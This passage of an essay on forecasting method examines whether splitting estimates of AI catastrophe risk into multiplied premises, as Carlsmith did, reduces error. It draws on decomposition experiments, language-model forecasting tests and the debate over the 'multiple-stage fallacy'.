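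Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found no such benefit. Some subjects gave a probability distribution for each almanac quantity directly, some gave distributions for parts that the experimenters had chosen, and others chose the parts themselves. Neither kind of decomposition significantly changed the accuracy of the central estimates or the calibration of the distributions, even though the subjects said the parts were easier to judge. However, direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. A gap between someone's direct and decomposed estimates could therefore come from opposite biases of similar size, in which case there is no reason to trust one over the other.

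In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) tested breaking an estimate into parts that are added together. In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to complete software projects and their subtasks, giving ranges of possible times with probabilities attached. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of their distributions, where outcomes should almost never fall. Neither breaking the projects into subtasks nor training in estimation helped, but a procedure that pushed the students to set generous upper and lower limits helped significantly. This is a reason to doubt that listing premises will by itself make people acknowledge how uncertain they are about AI risk.

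The probability of AI catastrophe is hard to judge, but it is not extreme in the way wheat production is. If the true probability is 10%, a direct estimate can be at most ten times too high, so decomposition has less error to correct than it had for car accidents. It would have more to correct if the true probability were one in a million. MacGregor and Armstrong count tiny numbers as extreme, such as an American's one-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism next year, but all the extreme quantities in their experiment were large.

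They also suggest comparing how much people's answers vary for the whole and for the parts, and keeping the direct estimate if the whole varies less. Carlsmith's reviewers provide data for only half of this check, the variation in the parts. Leaving out Thorstad, the reviewers who gave definite numbers differ by a factor of less than 10 on every premise, but by a factor of about 160 on the overall probability. This difference would favour using the parts if the overall figures were direct estimates, but most are products of the premises, and multiplication has spread them out. Completing the check would require direct estimates from people who have not multiplied premise probabilities.

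### Random error in averages and products

Probabilities can be combined by averaging or by multiplying, which affect random error differently. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, analyse decomposition with a measurement model from psychology. The model treats a stated probability as the person's underlying opinion plus a random error, which would be different if the person could answer again from a fresh start. From the errors in the parts, it calculates the random error of the combined figure and the percentage by which that error is higher or lower than the error of a direct judgment.

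The decompositions that Kleinmuntz went on to study, according to the University of Illinois' *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, ask for the probability of an event under different background conditions. The law of total probability then gives a weighted average of the answers. Suppose that the background event is a fair coin toss, so that both weights are known to be one half, and that each judgment has an independent error with variance s² (the variance is the average squared size of the error). Then:

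Variance of the average = (s² + s²) / 4 = 0.5s²

This is half the variance of a direct judgment. Now suppose that someone makes two judgments with the same error variance, but they concern two premises with probabilities near 0.9, and the person multiplies them. A small error in one premise changes the product by 0.9 times as much, so:

Variance of the product ≈ 0.9²s² + 0.9²s² = 1.62s²

Here, averaging halves the variance and multiplying raises it by 62%. If each judgment is typically off by 5 percentage points, the average is typically off by about 3.5 points and the product by about 6.4.

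Averaging helps less when people also have to judge the weights. In Lindley and colleagues' oil embargo example, the judged probabilities are 0.2 for an embargo, 0.7 for a crisis with one and 0.1 for a crisis without one. If all three judgments have an error variance of s², the combined figure has a variance of about 0.2²s² + 0.8²s² + (0.7 − 0.1)²s² = 1.04s², slightly more than that of a direct judgment. The last term comes from error in the probability of the embargo, and it grows with the embargo's effect on the probability of a crisis. Random error therefore falls most when the background event is about as likely as not and has little effect on the answer, because the two conditional judgments are then almost two estimates of the same probability.

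Using more background events gives a forecaster more judgments to average. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), by Andradóttir and Bier, studies how the number of events affects a forecast's precision. If n events are equally likely with known probabilities, and the judgments have independent errors with variance s², the forecast's variance falls to s²/n. But with each extra event, the forecaster also has to imagine a more specific situation.

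The result for products depends on the assumption that people's errors are the same size in percentage points at every level of probability. If errors are instead the same size in log-odds, as Lindley and colleagues preferred to assume, they are smaller in percentage points near 0 and 1. The table compares the two assumptions. Each entry is the variance of the combined figure divided by the variance of one direct judgment of the same event, calculated with approximations that hold for small errors. "Shared" means every part has the same error in the same direction.

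| | Equal errors in points, independent | Equal errors in points, shared | Equal errors in log-odds, independent | Equal errors in log-odds, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of two similar probabilities | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product of two premises at 90% | 1.62 | 3.24 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Product of Carlsmith's six premises | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

If errors are equal in log-odds, multiplying two premises at 90% reduces random error, because errors in near-certain premises are then small in percentage points. The figure of 0.05 for Carlsmith's premises probably overstates the benefit of multiplication. It rests on the assumption that someone who directly estimates a risk of about 5% will be wrong by as many percentage points as someone who estimates a probability of 50%, which is hard to believe. The log-odds columns are a better guide for small risks, and there Carlsmith's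 product has about 10% more variance than a direct judgment if the errors are independent, and about five times as much if they are shared.

So the number of premises matters less than whether their errors are correlated, and there is some reason to think they are. If a pessimistic mood raised the probability of every premise by the same proportion, a 47% rise in each would take the product from 1% to 10%, the range over which Carlsmith's own central estimate moves. A person's general view of how well institutions cope with danger could also affect their estimates for the premises about deployment, damage and disempowerment.

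All of this concerns random error. Averaging judgments does not remove a systematic error, such as a habit of stating probabilities too close to 50%, and multiplying probabilities can make it larger.

### Experiments on probabilities

The best experimental support for decomposing probabilities comes from averages. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The students gave direct probabilities as well as probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers combined mathematically. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, from the same family as the Brier score.

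The combined probabilities were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme judgments. One would expect both benefits from an average, which always lies between its highest and lowest inputs. A product of premise probabilities, by contrast, is lower than any of them when all are below 100%, and it becomes more extreme as premises are added.

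The experiment therefore supports a different kind of AI estimate from Carlsmith's. Someone could estimate the probability of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives before 2035, estimate it again for a later arrival, and average the two, weighting each by the probability of that arrival period. General knowledge questions, unlike AI forecasts, have answers that somebody already knows, but random error in stating a probability should affect both. Splitting the estimate this way would reduce error less if arrival dates were hard to judge and made a large difference to the risk.

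Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, come closer to testing a chain of premises. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events, which depend on more than one thing. The subjects judged some compound events holistically. They also gave the probability of one event and the conditional probability of another, which the researchers combined using the chain rule.

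The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that did not. The subjects also performed about as well on compound events as on simple ones, so the compound questions were apparently not much harder, which removes part of the reason for decomposing them. The result is evidence against the claim that multiplying premises improves forecasts, but it is not evidence that multiplying makes them worse. With 36 subjects, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in either direction. Shared errors have more chances to build up in a chain of six premises than in a compound of a few events.

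A more recent experiment combined the parts by a rule other than averaging or multiplying. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues paid 96 people in Spain according to how well they forecast three decisions in April 2019. One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. The others concerned a marijuana-based drink from Coca-Cola and the tennis player Rafael Nadal's schedule. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act and the decision-maker's actual chance of success. Finally, they answered the original question again.

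Nearly 64% of people gave at least one direct forecast that was on the opposite side of 50% from what their answers about the parts implied, for instance by saying that an election was unlikely while putting May's chance of winning above the minimum they thought she would accept.

The researchers tried four ways of turning the two parts into a forecast. A strict rule, which predicted action with certainty whenever the chance of success exceeded the minimum, did worse than the direct forecasts. Three softer rules did better, but partly by moving poor forecasts toward 50%, and they tended to make the best forecasters' predictions worse. One of the three cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%. This protects people who know little about politics or tennis from large penalties, but makes the rule useless for deciding whether the risk of AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%. Even after the improvement,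 about half of the forecasts scored worse than a constant 50% would have. The 288 forecasts also cover only three outcomes, so a rule could look good because it happened to suit those three.

When participants were asked the original question again after thinking about the parts, about 69% kept their answer. Those who changed it improved their Brier score by an average of 0.05. Thinking about the parts may therefore help even when people don't calculate an estimate from them, although those who revised their answers may have been the ones with the most obvious mistakes to correct.

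### The missing test of long chains

In a 2006 review of research on judgmental forecasting, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little work on when decomposition helps. Only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with holistic forecasts from a control group. The review, which *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes at length, describes many proposals for decomposition as "an act of faith" or as a way to make forecasts easier to defend.

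Most of the successes in the review involve series of numbers over time. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, people extended such series more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. In a 2005 study by Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson, people estimated the effects of several simultaneous events better one by one than all together. The review also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out. Carlsmith's third premise, on how much harder it is to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that look attractive, could well be less familiar to a forecaster than the overall question of whether AI will cause a disaster.

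*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these studies provide little evidence about multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no event. It gives Carlsmith's estimate as an example of that method. The post originally called the evidence for decomposition weak, and its author agreed to change the title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against it was equally weak. Another reader replied that the only possible verdict was "it depends", because only some questions split into parts that people know more about, and every decomposition ends in parts that somebody has to judge without splitting them further.

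A commenter on an earlier version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, pointed out that people who have to decompose a question usually think about it for longer, so an improvement may come from the extra effort. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment is open to this objection. Because time was limited, they gave the decomposition group only half as many problems as the direct group. Extra effort cannot explain why decomposition made the Argentine estimates so much worse, but it could explain part of the gain on other problems.

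The objection also applies to averages. The average of two independent direct judgments has a variance of 0.5s², the same as the average of two conditional ones. A fair control group would therefore make as many direct judgments as the other group makes conditional ones. The practical advantage of conditional questions may be that they make people think again instead of repeating their first answer.

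The strongest example of multiplication in the discussion was sports betting. A team's chance of winning the football World Cup depends on its chances in each round, and one commenter thought multiplying these was the only rational way to forecast the winner. Multiplication works well here because bookmakers can check their forecasts of single matches against thousands of results and correct any bias before they multiply. Nobody has a similar track record for forecasts of whether misaligned AI systems will go on to disempower humanity.

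The post proposed that four forecasters could settle whether decomposition reduces error in less than six hours by spending 20 minutes on each of 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not. The experiment would almost certainly be too small, because with about 35 forecasts for each method, chance variation in the outcomes would hide any difference of a realistic size.

### Tests with language models

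Language models can answer many more questions than human volunteers, and Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used them for a larger test in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The test used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether regulators would approve a particular drug by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read this material and the original research and gave a final probability. For comparison, it also forecast the same questions without the subquestions.

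The subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but when they repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual 95% standard. Since the result is this uncertain with 500 questions, a test with 70 would have little chance of detecting a difference of the same size.

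The gain came from better calibration. With the subquestions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, meaning its stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The model became slightly worse at telling apart the events that would and would not happen, scoring 0.083 instead of 0.091 (higher is better).

In this experiment, Gemini 3 Pro read the subforecasts and then made a holistic judgment, so the experiment did not test multiplication. It also did not hold effort constant, because the forecasts with subquestions drew on additional research, which the researchers carried out two days after the original research. For AI catastrophe, the result supports working through the premises before making an overall judgment, but it does not show whether the product of the premises' probabilities is more trustworthy than that judgment.

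Newer models may gain less from decomposition. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues had models of different sizes answer multi-step factual questions both directly and in parts. Answering in parts improved accuracy less in the most advanced models, but a disagreement between a model's two answers was still a good sign that it was making a mistake. Results on factual questions are only loosely relevant to forecasting, but this one suggests treating a gap between direct and decomposed estimates of AI risk as a reason to check both for errors.

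*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares forecasts by people and language models, includes questions about combinations of two events, but people forecast only the separate events. *ForecastBench* calculates the human forecasts for the combinations by treating the events as independent. It therefore has no holistic human forecasts to compare with the calculated ones, and can't test whether breaking an estimate into parts reduces human forecasters' error.

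Someone has to choose the premises before anyone can estimate them, and language models seem bad at predicting which subquestions will matter to their own forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a subquestion on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusions. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance for 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, then compared these lists with the disagreements in forecasts that models had written.

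The lists overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had randomly shuffled the subquestions between the two groups. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. On the Metaculus questions, the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. That may explain some of the mismatch there, but for basketball the predictions and the forecasts were based on the same scouting reports.

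This is a reason for caution about lists of premises, but a limited one. A crux here is something on which forecasts differ, and a premise can be essential even when every forecast agrees about it. If every forecaster gave the first premise in Carlsmith's argument a 95% probability, it would not be a crux, but the argument would still fail without it. Another limit is that Reber and colleagues measured agreement between lists of subquestions and did not test whether forecasts with better lists were more accurate.

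Some recent forecasting systems use decomposition to make the arithmetic reliable and easy to inspect. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes one that starts from the odds of an event and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each relevant factor. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The formula assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome. If an event starts at 20% and two pieces of evidence each have a ratio of 3, the formula gives 69%. But if the second piece only repeats the first, as when two news reports rely on the same source, the right answer is 43%. An estimate built from a chain of premises can also be wrong despite correct arithmetic if it ignores how the premises are related.

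*AlphaBet* (2026) gives its forecasting agent a stricter rule. The agent must use code for any chain of conditional probabilities, but only with numbers it found in its research, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". For AI catastrophe, that rule would allow some calculation of when advanced systems will arrive, because there are trends to extrapolate. It would rule out multiplying probabilities for most of the later premises, since nobody has counts of how often misaligned systems escape human control or how often people regain it.

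## How middling premise estimates distort the product

Some people tend to state probabilities too close to 50%. This error can affect every premise in a decomposed estimate, and multiplying them can turn small errors into a large one in the product. Yudkowsky made this one of his main objections to decomposed estimates, using an example from American politics.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1/64, so Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Morris (2016) recounts that Silver likened Trump to earlier weak candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, and that in January 2016 he still gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, only a 12% or 13% chance.

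Yudkowsky criticised the forecast in early 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, the two remaining stages left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky called this way of forecasting the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, instead of those they would give after seeing the earlier stages succeed, and that they overlook other ways of reaching a stage. He also argued that people favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable.

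The criticism of middling probabilities would apply even to someone who conditioned each stage correctly on the earlier ones and left out no routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky thought this error especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90%. But to match the market's 74%, a forecaster had to give Trump something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Without the market's estimate to support them, those numbers would have seemed rash. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

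Silver's forecast is only weak evidence for this charge. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky thought Silver's main mistake was probably a failure to condition. Silver later concluded that his starting estimate should have been 10% to 12%, as Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. A moderate increase at each of the six stages, from 50% to about 69%, would have produced that result, raising the total roughly sevenfold. Wang attributed the error to Silver going beyond the data and not building a real statistical model. If so, the six 50% figures were closer to placeholders than to estimates.

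### The arithmetic of compression

A simple model of compression halves the log-odds of every probability, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds:

stated odds = √(true odds)

The "true" probability is the one that the person's evidence supports. A true 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the person says 75%. Likewise, a true 10% becomes 25%, and 50% does not change.

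If an argument has six premises, each with a true probability of 90%, their product is 53%. Someone who estimates each at 75% gets 18%, about a third of the right answer. If an argument has three premises, each with a true probability of 10%, the product is 0.1%, but estimating each at 25% gives 1.6%, about 16 times too high. Estimates that are too close to 50% therefore make the product too low when most premises are likely and too high when most are unlikely.

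Compression can raise unlikely premises by a much larger factor than it lowers likely ones. Under this model, a premise above 50% never loses more than about 17% of its value, and the loss is greatest when the true probability is about 85%. The increase for unlikely premises has no such limit. Compression multiplies a true 10% by 2.5 and a true 1% by about 9. The increase in one premise at 10% is enough to offset the decreases in five at 90%, since the product of all six is 5.9% both before and after compression.

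The number of stages also affects the result. The table shows what a person who halves log-odds would calculate for two events, with true probabilities of 50% and 5%, after splitting each into equally likely stages.

| Number of stages | Estimate when the truth is 50% | Estimate when the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (holistic) | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 37% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.1% |

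The first column of estimates supports Yudkowsky's warning, since an even chance comes out at 3% when split into 20 stages. The second shows that a single habit can make a person's holistic and decomposed estimates differ. If the risk of AI catastrophe were 5%, this person would put it at 19% when asked directly and at 1% after multiplying ten stages. Splitting the question into four or five stages would give roughly the right answer, but only because the errors happen to cancel.

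### Correcting Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith assigns his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. If he had halved the log-odds of his underlying opinion on each premise, squaring the stated odds would recover those opinions, at about 78%, 94%, 31%, 78%, 31% and 99.7%. The product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.3%. Correcting the four premises above 50% multiplies the product by 1.76, but correcting the two at 40% multiplies it by 0.59, which almost cancels the increase.

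The assumed strength of the compression makes little difference. The corrected product would be 5.6% if compression had shrunk the log-odds of each of Carlsmith's premise estimates by a third, and 3.8% if it had shrunk them by two thirds.

This answers the objection that a general habit of hedging made Carlsmith's estimate far too low, but not a narrower objection, which Carlsmith raised, that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone could have that reluctance without overstating the probability of unlikely premises. Correcting only the four premises above 50% would raise the product to 9%.

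The calculation also does not show that the two 40% figures are right. Halving log-odds never moves an estimate across 50%, so it cannot turn a belief that alignment is probably very hard into a 40%. A critic who would give this premise 80% has to argue about the difficulty of alignment instead of about hedging. The correction also does not fix any errors from poor conditioning or omitted routes to catastrophe.

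Carlsmith's three-premise version shows the risk of correcting estimates mechanically. Squaring the odds of each premise lowers its product from 4.6% to 1.0%, a fifth of the corrected figure for the longer version. Before correction, the longer version's product is 5.1%, and someone who compressed every answer equally toward 50% would be unlikely to get two products that close. The match would therefore be evidence against compression, but Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent.

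Researchers could test this by giving one group of forecasters a few broad premises and another group many narrow ones for the same event. If people compress their estimates toward the middle, the second group's product should be lower. It could also be lower because those forecasters failed to condition each estimate on the earlier premises, so the test would work best with premises that are nearly independent.

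### Evidence for a pull toward 50%

Experiments on how people divide probability among a list of events offer some support for the charge. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's answers drifted toward equal shares for all the events on whatever list they saw. This effect is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability, known as an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. With four events, the starting point is 25%. For a premise that is either true or false, it would be 50%.

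The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert opinion into statistics, describes a similar problem called range-frequency bias, in which experts spread probability too evenly across categories, giving likely ones too little and unlikely ones too much.

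The wording of a question can change how people divide up the possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated parts of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 Americans. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities. The other estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. For someone who knows nothing about the weather, the right answer to both is one in seven, or 14%. The median answer was 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second.

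A second weather question covered five of the seven days, so the right answer without further information was 71%. The median answer was 60% with the yes-or-no wording and 71% with the other. The yes-or-no wording thus raised a low probability and lowered a high one, as the model of compression predicts. The two yes-or-no medians kept about 65% and 44% of the log-odds of the right answers, so halving the log-odds is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect when people have almost no other information. Lowering each of six premises from 71% to 60% lowers their product from 13% to 5%.

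Most of the effects were smaller than in the original study, and neither a business question with 30 possible answers nor a choice between bets showed a clear difference between the wordings. Another question asked people to read part of a recommendation letter and judge whether the candidate would get a job offer. The median was 70% with the yes-or-no wording and 50% with a wording that suggested ten possibilities. This is consistent with the second wording pulling estimates toward one in ten, but it is not evidence that the first pulled anyone toward 50%.

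*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation of why knowledge weakens the pull. In this theory, people judge a probability by bringing a sample of cases to mind and combining it with a prior that treats all the options alike. For a yes-or-no question, a standard formula for such a combination is:

estimate = (k + a) / (n + 2a)

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number in which the event happens, and a is the weight of the prior. If a is 1, nine cases out of ten give an estimate of 83%, while 90 out of 100 give 89%. With no cases at all, the estimate is 50%. If the theory is right, the pull toward 50% should be strong for Carlsmith's later premises, because nobody can remember any cases of misaligned AI systems disempowering humanity.

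The size of the correction also depends on the form of the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as the sum of a term for the evidence and a term for the ignorance prior, instead of shrinking log-odds. On a yes-or-no question, where the prior is 50%, giving the prior a weight of 10% and the evidence the rest limits stated probabilities to at most 95%. Carlsmith gave 95% for the sixth premise, so if his weight on the prior was constant, it was at most 10%. Removing a 10% weight from all six premises raises the product to 5.6%. His estimate is therefore fairly stable under either form of the bias.

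### Evidence that people are too confident

Other research points to the opposite error, overconfidence. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) lists both overconfidence and the pull toward equal shares among the most important biases when researchers ask experts for probabilities. Connolly and Dean's programming students were badly overconfident, but they gave ranges for quantities, and giving too narrow a range is not quite the same mistake as giving too extreme a probability on a yes-or-no question. The general knowledge experiments by Kleinmuntz and colleagues are closer to estimating the probability of a premise, and the probabilities that people estimated directly in those experiments tended to be too extreme.

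People could make both errors, estimating too close to 50% on questions they know little about and too confidently on questions they think they understand. It is hard to say which error forecasters of AI risk tend to make, because many of them have studied the subject for years without ever being able to check an answer.

The table corrects estimates from the earlier comparison of AI forecasts for each error separately. It doubles the log-odds of each premise in case the forecaster compressed probabilities toward 50%, and halves them in case the forecaster was overconfident to the same degree.

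| | Product as stated | Corrected for compression | Corrected for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (three premises) | 77% | 96% | 47% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 80% | 16% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Superforecasters' medians, 2023 | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.8% |

Correcting for compression makes Soares and Kokotajlo more pessimistic and the superforecasters far more optimistic, so the ratio between Kokotajlo's product and the superforecasters' rises from about 200 to more than 15,000. Correcting for overconfidence instead reduces the ratio to about 20. Someone who cites the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason to raise all low estimates of AI risk is therefore assuming that the true probabilities of the premises are high. The same reasoning would lower the superforecasters' estimate, because they put permanent disempowerment at 5% even after a trillion dollars of damage.

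Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that the multiple-stage fallacy had made their products too low, and the worry is at least arithmetically sound for their numbers. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% lies between his stated product and the product corrected for compression.

### Kaufman's reply

The example of the fallacy that Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen at death could later be revived. He combined about 30 probabilities of things going wrong, and compression can greatly distort the result of a list that long. If 30 possible failures each had a true probability of 1%, the chance of avoiding them all would be 74%. Someone who halved the log-odds would put each failure at about 9% and the chance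 of avoiding them all at 6%.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that all the probabilities were conditional on the earlier failures not happening, as a footnote in the original post had explained. He admitted that it is very hard to imagine having seen a string of surprising successes, and counted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He did not think he had left out any important alternative, since he gave the main one, reviving the body physically instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, a chance of under 0.1%.

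Kaufman agreed that forecasters have to guard deliberately against middling probabilities. He gave the example of someone who puts the chance of a war at 50%, of a war with Russia at 50% and of a war with China at 50%. Unless the only possible war is against both countries at once, those numbers imply a chance of war above 50%. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had a similar fault, because it included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the long list as a trick for biasing the answer.

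Kaufman also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the model's estimate had exceeded it. This makes it less likely that he padded the list on purpose, though someone can compress probabilities without any motive.

Kaufman argued more broadly that two supposed failures, Silver's forecast and his own, are weak evidence about whether a method usually helps. Listing the steps makes people think through a process and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He cited conversion funnels as a success. A business estimates what share of people will complete each step on the way to a purchase, then multiplies the shares. He said these estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate, but gave no figures.

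Conversion funnels show that multiplying many stages is not a mistake in itself. But a business, like a bookmaker, can usually count how many people complete each step, so it rarely needs to estimate probabilities by intuition and seldom compresses them toward the middle. Kaufman fairly asked readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, because Yudkowsky had chosen his two examples for being bad ones.

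### A five-stage estimate of AI catastrophe

A recent exchange about AI risk illustrates the charge of middling probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger estimated the risk by listing five ways humanity might escape. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply and checked a paraphrase of the five with the blogger.

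| Way of escaping catastrophe | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Other alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice dangerous behaviour and shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each of his probabilities assumed that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. He accepted that enough stages and "faux modesty about each stage" can make almost any event look improbable, but pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but argued that all three of Yudkowsky's charges applied.

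Harms objected to a passage in which Bentham's Bulldog recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which means relying on general uncertainty instead of the details. Suppose someone splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. Nobody knows much about 2093, so 99% might feel like a modest figure for that year, but the hundred figures together imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. Default numbers can therefore make a risk look large or small, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires many steps.

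Correcting for compression would not help Harms's case here, however. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chances that the five escapes fail at 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, and three of these are below 50%. If Bentham's Bulldog had halved the log-odds of all five, correcting them would lower the risk from 2.6% to 0.7%. To raise it substantially, Harms has to show that those three escapes are much less likely to work than Bentham's Bulldog thinks. Harms spends most of the reply on this, arguing that present training methods don't produce real alignment and that governments would not respond well to a warning. Harms also objects that the review counts some evidence at more than one stage, and that its 2.6% leaves out other dangers, such as people misusing AI, to which Bentham's Bulldog separately gives about 8%.

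Harms also uses middling numbers at one point. For a warning to save humanity, Harms writes, an AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quotes the review's own remark that five steps with an 80% chance each have about a one-in-three chance of all happening, and calls the blogger's 60% "insanely overconfident". But if each step deserved 95%, the product would be 77%. Listing the steps doesn't justify giving each one 80%, so that figure needs a separate argument.

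Harms would replace the five stages with two: whether anyone builds superintelligent AI, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Compression can still distort the result with fewer stages. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if someone builds it. A person who held those opinions but halved the log-odds when stating them would report that 2.9% as 15%, and the 90% chance of building it as 75%, for a total of 11%. With the original five stages, the same person would get 3.5%, much closer to the 2.6% they believed. Two stages would be the safer choice if the true risk were high. Harms thinks it is, and regards anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligent AI exists as either overconfident or uninformed.

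## Judging later premises as if the earlier ones were true

A forecaster who never pulls probabilities toward 50% can still get a badly wrong product by judging later premises based on today's world instead of assuming the earlier premises came true. Yudkowsky thought this was probably Silver's main mistake about Trump.

Assuming that the earlier premises are true can greatly change the estimated probability of a later one. If the earlier premises came true, that might show how hard a problem is, how well institutions cope, or whose view of the world to trust, and any of these can also affect the later premise.

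### A hidden common cause

Suppose that a catastrophe requires three premises, and that all three depend on whether some underlying problem is hard. The probability that it is hard is 0.3, and in that case each premise has a probability of 0.9. If it is easy, each has a probability of 0.2. The premises have no other connection. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

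Someone who multiplies 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 gets 7%. But the probability that all three are true is:

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.22

That is 22%, about three times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer with the correct conditional probabilities, which rise as the premises come true:

| | Probability that the problem is hard | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|
| Before any premise comes true | 30% | 41% |
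| After one comes true | 66% | 66% |
| After two come true | 90% | 83% |

A forecaster who says 41% each time is right about every premise taken alone, and could have an excellent record on single questions. The error appears only when the forecaster multiplies the probabilities, and it grows with the number of premises. With six such premises, the forecaster would get 0.5% when the right answer is 16%.

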